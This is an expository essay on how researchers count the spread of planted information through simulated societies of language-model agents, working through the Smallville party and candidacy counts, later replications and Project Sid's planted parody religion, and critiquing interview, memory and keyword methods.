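# Counting how planted information spreads in societies of language-model agents

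## Planting information in an agent society and counting who learns it

Diffusion experiments with language-model agents measure how information spreads through a group of AI programs that exchange messages. A researcher gives one or a few programs information the others lack, lets the group run, and then counts how many others have picked it up. The planted item might be an invitation to a Valentine's party, a joke religion, a political post or a forecast of tomorrow's temperature. Some researchers do this to see whether agents can organise themselves without a script. Others worry that a false belief could spread the same way.

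### Agents and societies

A large language model produces text that plausibly follows the text it is given. On its own, it keeps nothing between requests. A language-model agent is a program that gives such a model a persona (a written description of the character to play), a memory (text the program stores and can show the model later) and a way to act, such as sending a message, publishing a post or walking a figure across a map. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), a review of simulations built from such agents, describes much the same parts, along with a planning module that lets an agent reason about what to do next.

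In *Generative Agents* (2023), by Park, Morris and colleagues, each of 25 agents started with a one-paragraph description of its job, family and acquaintances. The program split the paragraph at its semicolons and stored each piece as a memory, then added everything the agent later perceived to the same list. The list soon grew too long for the model to read at once, so the program scored every entry for how recently the agent had used it, how important the model rated it and how well it matched the current situation. It showed the model only the highest-scoring entries. This affects counting because a fact can be in an agent's memory but not be shown to the model when somebody asks about it.

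The agents in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) are at the other extreme. Each decision is a separate request to the model, containing a social media post, the number of accounts the agent follows, the number of those that have shared the post, and an instruction to answer YES or NO to sharing it. The agent has no record of its earlier answers. Unlike a count among Park's agents, which depends on conversation, storage and retrieval all working, a count among these agents depends on one kind of choice, repeated many times.

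Verbs like "know" and "tell" are shorthand for what these programs do, and Park and colleagues give a similar warning about their own descriptions. An agent "knows" about a party if its memory contains a record of the party and the model uses that record in its answers.

Agents form a society, in the minimal sense these experiments need, when one agent's output can become another's input; a thousand agents that answer questions separately make up a survey. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) treats this direct transfer of text as the main difference between influence among agents and influence among people, which works through persuasion and norms over longer periods. The societies range in size from Park's 25 agents, through the 1,000-agent networks in Baumann and Starnini's simulations, to the 46,872 posting agents in the data Zerhoudi and colleagues collected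 from Moltbook, a social network where every account belongs to an agent.

### The procedure

The basic experiment has five steps.

1. **Choose a seed.** The seed is the piece of information that the experimenter plants. It should be something that the model could not have learned in training and would be unlikely to make up. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, used claims about the next day's temperature in Boston, partly because a model cannot settle such a claim from stored knowledge.
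2. **Place it.** The agents that start with the seed are the seed agents. Park and colleagues wrote each seed into the memory of one agent. Baumann and Starnini picked a random fraction of the agents and marked them as having already shared the post.
3. **Let the agents interact**, either for a fixed period or until nothing changes any more. Baumann and Starnini stop when a round of decisions produces no new sharers.
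4. **Detect** which agents hold the information.
5. **Report reach and time.** Reach is the share of agents other than the seed agents that hold the information when the experimenter takes the count. Time comes in whatever unit the simulation has, such as rounds, game days or hours.

Reach is $(H-S)/(N-S)$, where $N$ is the number of agents, $S$ is the number of seed agents, and $H$ is the number of agents that hold the information at the end, including seed agents. Many published figures are $H/N$ instead. The difference is negligible with one seed agent in a large society, but it can be large when there are many seed agents. Baumann and Starnini call a spread "global" once half of all agents, including seed agents, share the post. On one of their networks, the post that was hardest to spread met this criterion only when about 21% of the agents had it from the start. With that many seed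 agents, a run that only just met the criterion would have a reach of about 37%.

Experimenters can also control the source attached to planted information and the agents' motive to spread it. In the emergency-preparedness simulation in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), scripts fix which agents hear a message first, what it contains and which source it names, so a rumour can be attributed to a news organisation. *Project Sid* (2024) planted a religion through 20 priest agents that were given a strong motive to convert others, so the final count reflects that motive as well as the information itself.

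The rules of interaction can also determine much of the result. In the emergency-preparedness simulation, whenever an agent chooses to spread something, the software delivers the message to a random 70% of all agents. If two agents pass on the same rumour, about 91% of the society will have received it ($1-0.3^2$), regardless of what the rumour is or how the agents reason.

A run is one complete simulation. The agents inside a run influence one another, so a run with 1,000 agents gives only one observation of how far the seed spreads, and researchers must repeat the whole simulation to learn how much the result depends on chance. Banerjee and Moghaddas found a range of claims for which runs with identical starting conditions ended in one of two quite different outcomes. Baumann and Starnini ran each combination of post, network and seed fraction 100 times. Researchers can also add an unseeded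 control, an otherwise identical run in which they plant nothing, to measure how often the information turns up anyway.

### Hearing about a lecture and going to it

Suppose a simulated town has 21 agents, and the experimenter tells one of them that the library is hosting a beekeeping lecture on Thursday at six. On Thursday night, the experimenter counts how many of the other 20 have learned about the lecture.

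Fourteen of the agents can say that there was a lecture. This is awareness, which means the agent has received the information and can report it. Counted by awareness, reach is 70%.

An agent adopts information when it accepts, repeats or acts on it. Eight of the fourteen agents did so, by telling another agent the news or writing the lecture into their plans. If only these eight agents are counted, reach is 40%.

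Five of the eight went to the library. Two had the hour wrong and left before the lecture began, so three attended it together. Such joint action requires several agents to act on the same information in compatible ways, and here it comes to 15%.

All three percentages describe the same run, and a paper could truthfully report any of them as the share of agents the announcement "reached". But agents drop out between one percentage and the next for different reasons. An agent may know about the lecture but have no interest in bees, be interested but have the wrong time, or have the right time but forget to check its plan. Adoption is also a loose category, covering anything from repeating the announcement in one sentence to spending an evening at the lecture, so a paper that counts adopters needs to state what they did.

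Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, point out that in human groups, learning of a planned collective action is rarely enough to make bystanders take part. Zerhoudi and colleagues also distinguish knowing from acting in their study of agents. They tracked mentions of software tools and techniques across Moltbook and called the result awareness, because a post that mentions a tool does not show that its author can use it. In their account, exposure sets only an upper limit on adoption.

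Baumann and Starnini's figure counts adoption. An agent in their simulations sees the post only when one of its contacts has shared it, and an agent that answers NO has still read it. The final proportion of sharers therefore leaves out every agent that saw the post and declined to share it. A result of 50% in their simulations is not comparable to 50% in a town where the researcher asks who has heard the news.

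### Finding out who holds the information

Researchers detect spread in three ways. The first is to interview the agents. Park and colleagues asked every agent about each seed at the end of the simulation, and checked each "yes" against the dialogue in the agent's memory that had supplied the information. The second is to search the agents' text for keywords or shared phrases. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) groups Moltbook posts that share a run of two to five words and takes the earliest post as the seed. The third is to make each agent choose explicitly, as with Baumann and Starnini's YES or NO, and record the answer.

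Interviews identify agents that heard the news but never mentioned it, which a text search misses. But interviews rely on the model's account of itself, and Larooij and Törnberg warn that such agents may "recall" events they never experienced, so their answers are worth checking against their memory. In a text search, two agents may use the same phrase because one read the other or because their owners gave them similar instructions, and Zerhoudi and colleagues concede that their observational data cannot fully separate the two. Logged decisions avoid both problems, but they require a setting in which the experimenter has already reduced social life to a single choice.

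### Contacts, exposures and the two kinds of contagion

The contact network is the pattern of who can communicate with whom. An experimenter may define it in advance, as Baumann and Starnini do, or it may form as agents meet, for example in a café. An exposure is one instance of an agent receiving the information from another agent. Ten exposures may come from ten different contacts or all from the same one, and for some kinds of information this difference determines how far the seed spreads.

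In a simple contagion, each exposure has an independent chance of passing the information on. Centola and Macy give the example of a football score, which people repeat without needing to hear it from a second source. If the chance per exposure is $P$, an agent's chance of having learned the information after $E$ exposures is $1-(1-P)^E$. At $P=0.2$, five exposures give a 67% chance, whether they come from five agents or one.

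In a complex contagion, an agent usually needs support from several contacts before it adopts a belief or behavior, and hearing the same thing repeatedly from one contact is not enough. Centola and Macy's reasons are that people find a strange story more credible when different people tell it, and a protest worth joining once others have joined. Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2017), in *Complex Contagions*, add the rule of thumb that anything costly, difficult or unfamiliar is likely to spread this way. By that rule, news of the beekeeping lecture should spread as a simple contagion, while attendance might well be a complex one.

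A few links between distant parts of a society speed up a simple contagion, but a complex one can stall on them because an agent at the far end hears from only one source. Complex contagions spread better in clusters where an agent's contacts also know one another.

Researchers can test which kind of contagion occurs among language-model agents by measuring the adoption curve, the probability that an agent adopts a claim as a function of how many of its contacts already endorse it. Banerjee and Moghaddas told a model how many of its ten peers had accepted a temperature forecast and asked it to answer ADOPT or DECLINE, repeating this for every number from zero to ten. The curve was S-shaped, low for a few endorsements and then rising steeply, as expected under complex contagion.

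Baumann and Starnini's agents get a new chance to share each time another of their contacts does so. If $f(m,k)$ is the probability of a YES when $m$ of an agent's $k$ contacts have shared, the probability that the agent has shared by then is

$$1-\prod_{m'=1}^{m}\bigl(1-f(m',k)\bigr).$$

If $f$ were the same at every step, this would again be the formula for simple contagion. In practice $f$ mostly rises with the number of contacts who have shared, but how early it rises depends on the post. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared, the agent shared a post in favour of gun ownership with probability 0.82, but each of three other political posts with probability at most 0.23. So the same model came close to simple contagion for the gun post and was well short of it for the other three.

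The receivers' personas affect how far a message spreads as much as its content does. When Banerjee and Moghaddas gave their model a credulous persona, it adopted both plausible and implausible forecasts after a single endorsement. With a hardened, sceptical persona, it never adopted a forecast, even when all ten peers had. An experimenter could therefore change the count from nearly everyone to no one by rewriting a few lines of persona, while keeping the seed, the seed agents and the network the same.

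A high count is hard to interpret as a sign of a particular ability. Agents that plan well together may produce one, as may a seed agent that is good at persuading others, but agents that greet everyone they meet, relay whatever they last heard and accept what they are told will also produce one. The three agents at the lecture are better evidence of coordination than the fourteen that had heard of it, provided that the three would not have been in the library at six anyway. Evidence of manipulation needs to show that agents accepted something they would otherwise have rejected, and that the sender's efforts were the reason.

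## Interview counts of a party and a candidacy in Smallville

The practice of planting a fact and then asking every agent about it comes from Park and colleagues. Their 25 agents lived in Smallville, a simulated town with houses, a college dormitory, shops, a park, a bar and a cafe. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, wrote everything the agents said and planned. The researchers began by giving each of two agents a fact that no other agent had. Isabella Rodriguez, who runs Hobbs Cafe, planned to hold a Valentine's Day party there, and Sam Moore was running for mayor. The agents then interacted for two game days without the researchers stepping in again.

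### How the news gets from one agent to another

The software has no dedicated mechanism for spreading news. An agent hears about the party only if another agent notices the first, starts a conversation and mentions the party, and any of these steps can fail.

At every time step, a server finds the agents and objects within a fixed visual range of each agent and adds them to that agent's memory stream, the list of its memories. If Maria Lopez, a student and regular customer, walks into the cafe, Isabella's memory stream gains an entry about what Maria is doing. The program then gives the model a short description of Isabella, the new observation and a summary of Isabella's memories about Maria, and prompts it to decide whether Isabella should react or carry on with her plan. If the model's answer involves talking to Maria, the program starts a conversation.

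The model writes Isabella's opening line from much the same material, so it has no reason to bring up the party unless the party appears somewhere in that text. Whether it does depends largely on retrieval, the step that picks out the highest-scoring memories. For each memory, the program computes

$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}.$$

Recency falls by 0.5% for every game hour since the program last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when the program first stores the memory (it gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date). Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation, using numerical representations of the two texts. The program rescales all three scores to between 0 and 1, then adds them.

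Two days without retrieval lower the raw recency value only to about 0.79, but the rescaling magnifies small differences and always gives a 0 to the memory that has gone longest without retrieval. Each retrieval restarts the decay, so memories of the party keep a high recency score in an agent that keeps discussing it, while an agent that heard about it once may retrieve newer entries instead.

Maria's side of the conversation works in the same way. The program retrieves her memories about Isabella and about Isabella's last remark, and the model decides whether and how she answers. The two take turns until one ends the conversation, which then becomes part of Maria's memory stream. The party can then come up in her conversations with others. It can also enter her plans, because the program stores plans as memories too. In the run that Park and colleagues report, Isabella asked Maria to help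 decorate the cafe, and that night Maria invited Klaus Mueller to the party. Her written description includes a crush on him.

News of Sam's candidacy spread similarly. Sam told Tom Moreno about it at the grocery store, and Tom later discussed Sam's chances with John Lin, who had already heard about it from someone else. The conversation between Tom and John was an exposure for both of them, but it did not increase the count.

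### Two questions and two counts

At the end of the second day, Park and colleagues interviewed all 25 agents. They asked each agent "Did you know there is a Valentine's Day party?" and whether it could say who was running for mayor. They labelled each answer "yes" if it showed knowledge of the fact and "no" otherwise. Tamara Taylor got two "no" labels because she had not heard of a party and was not sure who was running. Klaus got two "yes" labels because he named Isabella, the cafe and the date, and said that Sam had expressed interest in running.

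The number of agents that knew about Sam's candidacy rose from one to eight, or 32% of the town. The number that knew about Isabella's party rose from one to thirteen, or 52%. Every agent that answered "yes" had heard the news in a dialogue.

These percentages include Sam and Isabella, who knew from the start. Leaving out the seed agent in each case lowers the percentages slightly. Of the other 24 agents, 7 learned of the candidacy, a reach of $(8-1)/(25-1)$, or 29%, and 12 learned of the party, a reach of $(13-1)/(25-1)$, or 50%.

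Differences in the interview questions, differences in the seed agents' situations, or chance could each account for the gap of five agents, so the gap does not show that an invitation spreads better than a political announcement. The party question mentions the party, so an agent only has to recognise it, whereas the mayor question requires the agent to come up with Sam's name. Isabella, the seed agent for the party, works at a cafe where, according to Park and colleagues, many agents initially chose to have lunch, so potential guests came to her.

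The researchers also asked every agent whether it knew of each of the others, and counted a pair as connected if each knew of the other. Over the two days, the share of connected pairs rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 to about 222 of the 300 possible pairs among 25 agents. Most agents knew of most others by the end, yet 12 of the 25 gave no sign of knowing about the party. Agents can know of each other without having talked at length, and some of these acquaintances may have formed too late to help spread the news. Still, I doubt that a shortage of contacts was the main reason the news reached only about half the town.

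### What the memory check can and cannot find

An agent may answer "yes" without having heard anything, either because the model tends to agree with questions or because a party is an easy guess in mid-February. The memory check is a good defence against such false positives. Park and colleagues found none for the party or the candidacy, but when they checked the 453 answers about whether agents knew of each other, six (1.3%) had no basis in memory.

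The researchers describe the check only for "yes" answers, so an agent that has heard the news but fails to report it counts as a "no". Rajiv Patel, for example, had heard about Sam's candidacy, but when asked about the election he replied that he hadn't been following it too closely. Tom said he wasn't sure whether there was a Valentine's Day party, but added that he needed to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, if there was one. The program had retrieved his memory of planning that discussion but not his memory of hearing about the party.

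Both answers come from separate interviews in which the researchers tested how believable the agents were. They show that interviews of this kind can miss agents that have heard the news, but it isn't clear whether the counts of 8 and 13 left out either agent. In one condition of the same tests, the model had no access to an agent's stored observations. An agent called Abigail Chen denied knowing Rajiv in that condition, although she described him warmly when her memory was available. Her experiences were the same in both cases, and only the text shown to the model had changed.

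If the "yes" answers are all correct, 8 and 13 are minimum figures for the number of agents that had received the news, because a search through the memories of the agents that said "no" could only have raised them. Rajiv should be included in a count of how far the news spread through conversation, but it is doubtful whether he should be in a count of agents that could use it, because the retrieval step that failed in his interview also supplies the material for his conversations and plans.

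### One run, an eager host and polite guests

Park and colleagues report a single run of the whole town. Simulating 25 agents for two days took several days of real time and cost thousands of dollars, so it's understandable that they didn't repeat it, but each of their two figures is therefore one observation. Whether an early conversation takes place can change who hears the news for the rest of the simulation. They also describe no control run without the planted information. That probably matters little for Sam's candidacy, but a language model might well suggest a Valentine's party by itself on 13 February. The researchers' diagram of how the news spread from Isabella to 12 other agents makes this an unlikely explanation for most of the count.

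Isabella's seed also gave her a reason to spread it. She started out intending to hold a party and needed guests, so she invited friends and customers whenever she saw them. *Affordable Generative Agents* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a cheaper version of the simulation, describes her as planning to invite as many people as possible. The priests in *Project Sid* had a stronger motive of the same kind. An agent that knew about the party but didn't care who came might have told far fewer people.

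Yu and colleagues repeatedly simulated a smaller town with only Isabella, Klaus and Maria in it, and their results show most clearly how much the starting descriptions determine. The two students' descriptions have them eating lunch at Hobbs Cafe, so they go there, meet Isabella, and she invites them. After enough repetitions, the three agents stopped producing new kinds of activity, and what they did closely matched their written profiles. The researchers concluded that the randomness in the model's output mostly changes the wording of what agents do. I think "the agents spread the invitation" is a fair description in a town that small, but the invitation spread mainly because whoever wrote the students' descriptions had them eat lunch at Hobbs Cafe.

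Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests helpfully, made their agents too cooperative. When other agents suggested that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event to her party, she rarely said no, even though neither suited her character. Over time her own interests shifted towards those of her visitors. Agents this cooperative are easy to inform, because awareness only requires them to stop to talk, answer politely and let the other side finish.

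That 12 agents learned about the party is therefore weak evidence of persuasion or coordination, and only five of them came. The count does show that a fact written into one agent's memory could survive repeated storage, retrieval and conversation, and reach half of a small town without anyone scripting its route. This was not guaranteed with a 2023 model that could read only a small part of an agent's memory at once.

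### Later studies of the same party

At least three later studies reused Smallville and its Valentine's party. Yu and colleagues repeated both the party and candidacy counts. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Infected Smallville*, repeated the party count but used a different method to detect who knew. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AgentLens*, traced how the news travelled but did not publish a total.

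| Study | Runs | How the researchers detected knowledge | Agents that knew of the candidacy | Agents that knew of the party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 1 | Interviews, with a memory check of each "yes" | 8 | 13 |
| Yu and colleagues | Several, number not given | Evaluation modelled on the original; no memory check reported | 4 to 12 | 12 to 17 |
| Choi and colleagues, no news article | 3 | Reading the agents' memories | Not counted | 13, 12, 13 |
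| Choi and colleagues, swine flu article | 3 | Reading the agents' memories | Not counted | 13, 8, 11 |
| Choi and colleagues, diabetes article | 1 | Reading the agents' memories | Not counted | 13 |

#### A cheaper architecture

Yu and colleagues wanted to cut the cost of the simulation without changing how the agents behave. When an agent's new plan is nearly identical to an old one and the objects it needs are available, their program reuses the old sequence of actions instead of calling the model again. When two agents talk, the program gives the model a summary of about 100 tokens (the word fragments that models read and that providers charge for) and a label for the relationship, such as "acquaintances". These replace 30 to 45 retrieved events, which took up about 2,000 tokens. In the 25-agent town, the changes reduced token use to 42.7% of the original.

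They then compared how far the news spread. Across their runs, between 4 and 12 agents knew about Sam's candidacy and between 12 and 17 knew about the party, which they consider similar to the original 8 and 13. Both ranges contain the original figures, but I don't think this is much evidence that the cheaper agents spread news equally well. Each original figure comes from one run, and the new ranges are hard to interpret without knowing the number of runs, since more runs tend to widen a range. The original 13 for the party is near the bottom of the new range, so the cheaper agents might spread invitations somewhat further. That wouldn't be surprising, because the summaries replace the text from which the model writes conversations. To find out, one would need to run both versions several times and compare the counts.

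The ranges are more useful as evidence of how much results vary by chance. If they include Sam and Isabella, as the comparison with 8 and 13 suggests, reach varied from 13% to 46% for the candidacy and from 46% to 67% for the party, with the same agents, seeds and software. The highest count for the candidacy and the lowest for the party were both 12 agents. A researcher who ran this town only once could have found that 12 agents knew about Sam's candidacy, or only 4, without making a mistake.

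#### A party during an epidemic

Choi and colleagues used the town to test whether the threat of disease makes agents less sociable. They ran three simulations normally through 13 February and then split each into two branches. In one branch, every agent read a newspaper article about a swine flu epidemic before going to bed, while in the other they read nothing. At 4:55 p.m. the next day, five minutes before the party, the researchers went through the agents' memories by hand and counted those that knew about it. On average, 12.67 agents knew in the branches without the article and 10.67 in the branches with it. Average attendance differed much more, at 7.33 without the article and 1.33 with it.

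Because the two branches of a simulation share all of 13 February, any difference between them must have arisen on the 14th. In the second simulation, 8 agents in the swine flu branch and 12 in the other knew about the party. At most 8 can have known when the branches split, so at least 4 of those 12 learned about the party on the day it took place. A count taken a day earlier would therefore have been lower.

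The differences mostly don't depend on how much the agents talked. In the first simulation, the agents had 75 conversations on 14 February after reading about swine flu and 153 without the article, yet 13 agents knew about the party in both branches. The second simulation had the most conversations of any swine flu branch (83) and the fewest informed agents. Whether Isabella postponed the party is a better predictor. She held it as planned in the first simulation, despite the epidemic, and postponed it in the second and third, the two in which fewer agents knew about it.

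This is only three pairs of runs, and I would not put much weight on it. But it fits the suspicion that the party count depends heavily on a host who keeps inviting people. (It also raises an awkward question of classification. An agent that first hears of the party when Isabella says it is postponed has learned something about the party, and the published description of the count doesn't settle whether that agent is included.)

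The version with an article about type 2 diabetes produced 148 conversations and 13 informed agents, much like the version without an article. This makes it less likely that just any bad health news would have the same effect, but Choi and colleagues ran the diabetes version only once.

Several of these results match the original count of 13, but almost everything else about the measurement changed, which makes the match less impressive. Choi and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a much newer model. They had the model rate from 0 to 10 how natural it would be to start a conversation and used the rating as a probability, so a 7 meant a 70% chance. They limited conversations to eight turns. They also counted before the party, whereas Park and colleagues interviewed their agents after it, when an agent could have learned about the party by walking in on it.

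Most importantly, reading memories and interviewing agents measure different things. Reading Rajiv's and Tom's memories would have shown that both had heard the news. For their own interviews on other subjects, Choi and colleagues abandoned the original retrieval method because it often left out critical information, and instead gave the model up to 1,000 unsummarised memories. If the original interviews missed agents for the same reason, the news in 2023 may have reached more than 13 agents, and the newer agents fell short of the old ones rather than matching them. A smaller problem is that the attendance figures explicitly exclude Isabella, but it is unclear whether the awareness figures do. If the count of 13 includes her, the news reached 50% of the other agents; if not, it reached 54%.

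#### Tracing the route

Neither of these studies shows who told whom. Lu and colleagues built a program, AgentLens, that displays each agent's movements and conversations as a line on a timeline and lets a user search all the agents' memories for a word. In their example, the user gives Isabella the plan for a party and searches for "party" on the first day. Most of the matches are in conversations with Isabella, but in one, Ayesha Khan, a student, tells a third agent about the party. Ayesha's starting description doesn't mention a party, so she must have learned about it after the simulation began.

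To find out where Ayesha heard about the party, the program looks for earlier events that may have caused her remark. If the simulation recorded which memories a decision used, the program follows that record. Otherwise it compares the text of the remark with the text of earlier events and highlights any that are similar enough. The search found an earlier conversation in which Isabella had asked Ayesha to help with preparations. Similar text alone would be weak evidence that one event caused the other, since everyone who mentions the party uses similar words. But the user could confirm that the conversation had happened and that Ayesha knew nothing beforehand, which makes Isabella the likely source. Lu and colleagues also say that the news spread faster as more agents passed it on, but they give no figures for this.

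Their other example shows a problem with the memory check. Sam was writing a novel in the same room as Isabella and another agent, Giorgio, who were talking about the party. The program stored an observation of their conversation, including its topic, in Sam's memory. Given that Sam didn't know Giorgio well, the model generated a decision that he should not join in. Sam had learned about the party without taking part in any conversation about it. Someone who checked his memory only for a dialogue, as Park and colleagues describe doing, could have rejected a truthful "yes" from him. No "yes" failed the check in their run, so this evidently did not affect their totals.

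Tracing how information spread is hard even with good tools. Lu and colleagues asked 14 people to reconstruct how a topic such as the party had spread. Nearly all of them considered this impossible with a replay of the simulation and plain text logs, and nine managed it with AgentLens. One participant noticed that an agent could observe what Isabella was doing in the next room, which affected the agent's later decisions. If the software's visual range ignores walls, some of the agents in a Smallville count may have learned about the party through a wall.

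## Keyword counts of a religion and memes in Minecraft

In a town of 25 agents, researchers can interview every agent or read its memories to find out which ones know about a party. With hundreds of agents, a computer search of the text they produce is much quicker. In *Project Sid*, the company Altera used such a search to track the spread of a religion through a society of 500 agents, counting an agent as a convert once it had said certain words.

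The agents lived in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make things from them. Altera, which wants to build what it calls digital humans, was trying to measure how far agents could progress towards a civilisation, and treated the spread of culture as one sign of progress. Its chief executive, Robert Yang, later conceded that there is no settled way to measure such progress. In an interview for *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world* (Mitchell, 2025), he asked whether it is really good if one agent can convince everybody of its idea, since the idea might be misinformation.

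### Twenty missionaries in one town

Altera ran the 500-agent simulation once, for 9,000 seconds (two and a half hours). The map measured 1,000 by 1,200 units and contained six towns, each a circle with a radius of 50. The program placed 33 agents at random in each town and the other 302 in the countryside, so the towns were about 16 times as densely populated as the countryside. Agents could go anywhere, talk to anyone and do anything the game allows, and each started with a memory of where the towns were. Altera also simulated more than 1,000 agents at once, but its game server couldn't keep up and some agents sometimes stopped responding, so all its results on culture come from the 500-agent run.

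A language model made up the personalities of 480 of the 500 agents. Altera gives the example of Nona, who is laid-back and puts off tasks. The other 20 agents were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster, and they all started in the town of Meadowbrook. The description suggests that they were among the town's 33 starting agents, which would make about 60% of Meadowbrook's first inhabitants priests.

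Altera published the configuration of one priest, Norman. His four personality traits all concern recruitment. He is a passionate Pastafarian who wants to convert others, he can't help inviting people, and he is determined to spread the faith as widely as possible. He also has a talent for reframing other people's interests so that they will want to join, which comes close to an instruction in how to persuade. The traits give him no occupation and no other interests. Each trait includes the full name of the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster, so the words that Altera later searched for were already in the priests' instructions.

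Whether instructions like these spoil an experiment depends on what the experiment is meant to test. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 studies of language-model societies, found that 50.6% of prompts imposed constraints that settled the outcome in advance. But its criteria allow researchers to give agents a strong disposition in order to study its effects. Norman's traits are therefore fine in a study of how far 20 tireless missionaries can spread a message, but they would be a serious fault in a study of whether agents develop religions by themselves. Altera is clear that it introduced the religion as a fixed doctrine. Press coverage may have given readers a different idea. TechRadar's *AI characters find religion in Minecraft* reported that the characters "suddenly found religion", although it did mention the priests.

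### Who counts as a convert

Early in the run, the priests' conversations often contained "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", so Altera used these keywords as a proxy for conversion. It counted any other agent that said either keyword as a "direct convert", and one that said only "Pasta" or "Spaghetti" as an "indirect convert". One utterance was enough, and an agent could move from unconverted to indirect to direct, but never back.

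Both counts rose steadily and were still rising after two hours. Altera shows them as curves and gives no totals in the text, so there is no final percentage to compare with the 50% that the party reached in Smallville. The comparable figure would be the number of converts, excluding priests, divided by 480.

Keyword detection has several advantages. It covers everything that every agent says throughout the run, whereas Park and colleagues relied on interviews at the end. It gives the time of each conversion without interrupting the agents with questions. Once the researcher has chosen the words, it requires no judgement from a person or a model, so anybody with the logs would get the same count. "Pastafarian" is a good keyword because an agent is unlikely to say it when discussing something unrelated to the religion.

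The weakness is that the rule takes no account of what the speaker means. Suppose four agents, none of them priests, each say one thing about food or religion during a run:

| Agent | What the agent says | Keyword rule | A reader's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | "Stop asking. I will never join the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster." | Direct convert | Refuses to join |
| Ben | "Norman went on about his Spaghetti Monster for so long that my sheep escaped." | Direct convert | Has heard of the church and is complaining |
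| Cleo | "Can someone bring pasta to the dance on Friday?" | Indirect convert | Is talking about food |
| Dev | "Six more people from Riverbend are coming to worship our noodly lord." | Unconverted | Believes and recruits |

The rule counts three agents as converts, but a reader finds only one convert, whom the rule missed. In a large society, false positives and misses would partly cancel out, so the total could look about right even if many of the agents counted were not converts.

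Ada and Ben have at least heard of the church, so a direct conversion is decent evidence of awareness, even when it is weak evidence of belief. The evidence of awareness is imperfect because the training text of large language models almost certainly covers Pastafarianism, and an agent could in principle mention it without having heard of it from anyone in the game. Larooij and Törnberg warn more generally that a model may draw on prior knowledge when the researcher wants the simulation itself to produce the result. Here, prior knowledge probably affects the content of the religion more than its name. An agent that has heard only the name can supply the doctrine from the model's training, so an eloquent convert may not have learned much from a priest.

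Politeness could also inflate the count if Altera's agents are as agreeable as those in Smallville. An agent that tells Norman the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster sounds fun counts as a direct convert for the rest of the run, even if it then goes back to fishing.

Altera's description of its agents gives another reason for caution, because it suggests that an agent may praise the Spaghetti Monster without any change in its goals. Each agent runs ten modules at the same time, with separate ones for talking and acting, and Altera warns that these can contradict each other. For example, an agent might answer "Sure thing!" to a request for a pickaxe while another module decides to go exploring. To reduce such mismatches, a central module called the Cognitive Controller makes the main decisions and passes them on to the others. But according to Altera's undated blog post *What is Project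 Sid?*, the company also designed its agents to chat, in some contexts, about ideas detached from reality. Altera logged goals as well as speech, so it could have checked whether converts started planning services or seeking recruits, but it reports no such comparison.

### A count that can only rise

Agents never move down the scale, so neither the number of direct converts nor the total number of converts can fall. The number of indirect converts can fall only when some of them become direct converts. An agent that joins the church and later leaves still counts as a convert at the end. Altera planted a fixed doctrine partly to study its "potential dilution", but an agent that goes from talking about the Spaghetti Monster to talking only about spaghetti still counts as a direct convert.

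This also makes continued growth less informative than it sounds. Imagine that the priests had no influence at all, and that in any ten minutes each of the other 480 agents had a 2% chance of saying "pasta" or "spaghetti" for reasons of its own. The run lasted 15 such periods, so by the end the share of agents that had said one of the words at least once would be

$$1-(1-0.02)^{15}\approx 0.26.$$

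That is about 125 converts, with the total still rising. The 2% is an invented figure, and the real rate was probably lower, certainly for the word "Pastafarian". Minecraft has no pasta, so even the indirect keywords may be rare without priests. Only a control run without priests could measure the rate, and Altera reports none for the religion.

Words that nobody planted sometimes spread among agents. *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (2024) reports that agents passed on talk of caves, hills and treasure that had no basis in their prompts. Hashtags also started with a single agent and spread to others in its cluster. If a researcher had planted a story about treasure in that society, a keyword count would have overstated the story's spread by including mentions of treasure that the agents would have made anyway.

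Steady growth also doesn't show that converts made further converts. If, every ten minutes, each of the 20 priests got one new agent to say a keyword, they would have 300 direct converts by the end of the run, even if no convert recruited anyone. When converts recruit too, growth usually speeds up at first because the number of recruiters increases. Altera describes its curves as rising steadily, which fits recruitment by the priests alone at least as well as it fits recruitment by converts.

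A second run would also have helped. Altera explains in its blog post that a small defect in one agent's behaviour can affect results for the whole society. In its example, a queen delegates tasks to managers, who delegate to workers, and one failure of communication can take the group further and further from its goal. A priest that walks to another town early on, or gets stuck in a cave, might similarly change the number of converts. Altera did repeat its experiment on voters and tax campaigners four times per condition, with controls, but that experiment involved only 29 agents for 20 minutes. Repeating the 500-agent run would presumably have cost far more.

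### How far the words travelled and who heard them first

Altera also measured how much of the map the religion covered. It combined the areas in which other agents could hear each convert, counting overlaps once, and found that the total area grew as priests and converts travelled to other towns.

The area that converts cover can grow without any new converts, because ten who wander off in different directions can cover nearly ten times as much ground as ten standing together in Meadowbrook. Much of that area may also be empty, since the countryside started with only about one agent for every 3,800 square units. I would treat the area as a record of where converts went, which is useful because a religion confined to one town has little chance of reaching the other five.

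Altera drew a network of exposures to trace who had influenced whom. For each agent that converted, the network marks the first time it heard a religious keyword as its "critical" exposure and any later ones as non-critical. The proportions of critical exposures that came from priests and from converts could show whether the priests spread the religion almost entirely by themselves or the converts had begun to spread it without them, which the curves leave open. Altera published the network as a diagram but does not state these proportions in its text.

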